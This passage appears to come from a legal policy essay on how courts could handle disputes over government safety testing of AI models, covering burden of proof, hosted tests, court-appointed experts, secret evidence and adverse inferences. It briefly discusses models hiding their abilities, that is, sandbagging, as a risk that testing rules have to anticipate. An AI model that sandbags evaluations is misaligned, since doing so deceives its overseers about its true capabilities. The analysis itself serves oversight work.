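This order replaces a question that nobody can answer with several smaller ones that a judge can decide. Whoever says that a condition has been met would have to prove it, which is reasonable for a question such as whether an experiment stopped for two days. The conditions must not all depend on finding something dangerous, because they would then never be met for a model that successfully hid its abilities. The first two steps alone would take about seven weeks, during which the developer would have to hold back the release.

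The terms of a hosted test should also protect the evidence. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines it provided. Cen and colleagues report that after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching, someone deleted their programs and results from one machine, and each side blamed the other. Officials who visit a developer should therefore be able to keep their own record of the results, even if they cannot take the weights.

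An independent expert could help with the facts that neither side can see in full. American judges can appoint one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the EU's General Court can commission an expert report, and English judges can direct both sides to use a single expert. An expert with a security clearance could read the secret questions, inspect the developer's site and tell the judge whether the questions could be run there safely. Such an expert would be hard to find, because, as Cen and colleagues note, AI expertise is scarce and many experts have conflicts of interest. A former employee of the developer or a contractor of the office would probably not reassure the other side.

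A confidential hearing works better for the developer's secrets than for the government's. The government's lawyers can read a description of the developer's hardware in confidence and still answer it, but the developer cannot answer intelligence it is not allowed to see. In *Kadi*, the Court of Justice said that EU judges may examine secret evidence themselves and consider whether a summary would be enough for the other side. If the authority withholds the evidence even from the judges, the judges must decide without it, and the authority may then lose if it has the burden of proof. British judges can use security-cleared advocates, as in *Bank Mellat*. American judges can also read documents in private, but Justice Gorsuch was pleased that the Supreme Court had decided *TikTok* without the government's secret evidence.

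Finally, a judge can draw an adverse inference, assuming that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. If the developer refused to disclose whether it had removed dangerous material from the training data, the judge could assume that it had not, which would make sandbagging a likelier explanation for the gap. Similarly, if an office refused to try supervised access and gave no reason, the judge could conclude that supervised access would have worked. But a developer that refuses to hand over a copy of the weights has not withheld the evidence if it offers to let officials examine them, and a judge should not treat a legal challenge to the order as a sign of guilt.

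Cen and colleagues would let a company accept an adverse inference instead of giving access. This can work in a lawsuit over money, where the company loses on that point, but it is much less useful for a safety test. Assuming that the model is dangerous might justify delaying its release, but officials would still not know which attacks the model makes possible or how to defend against them.
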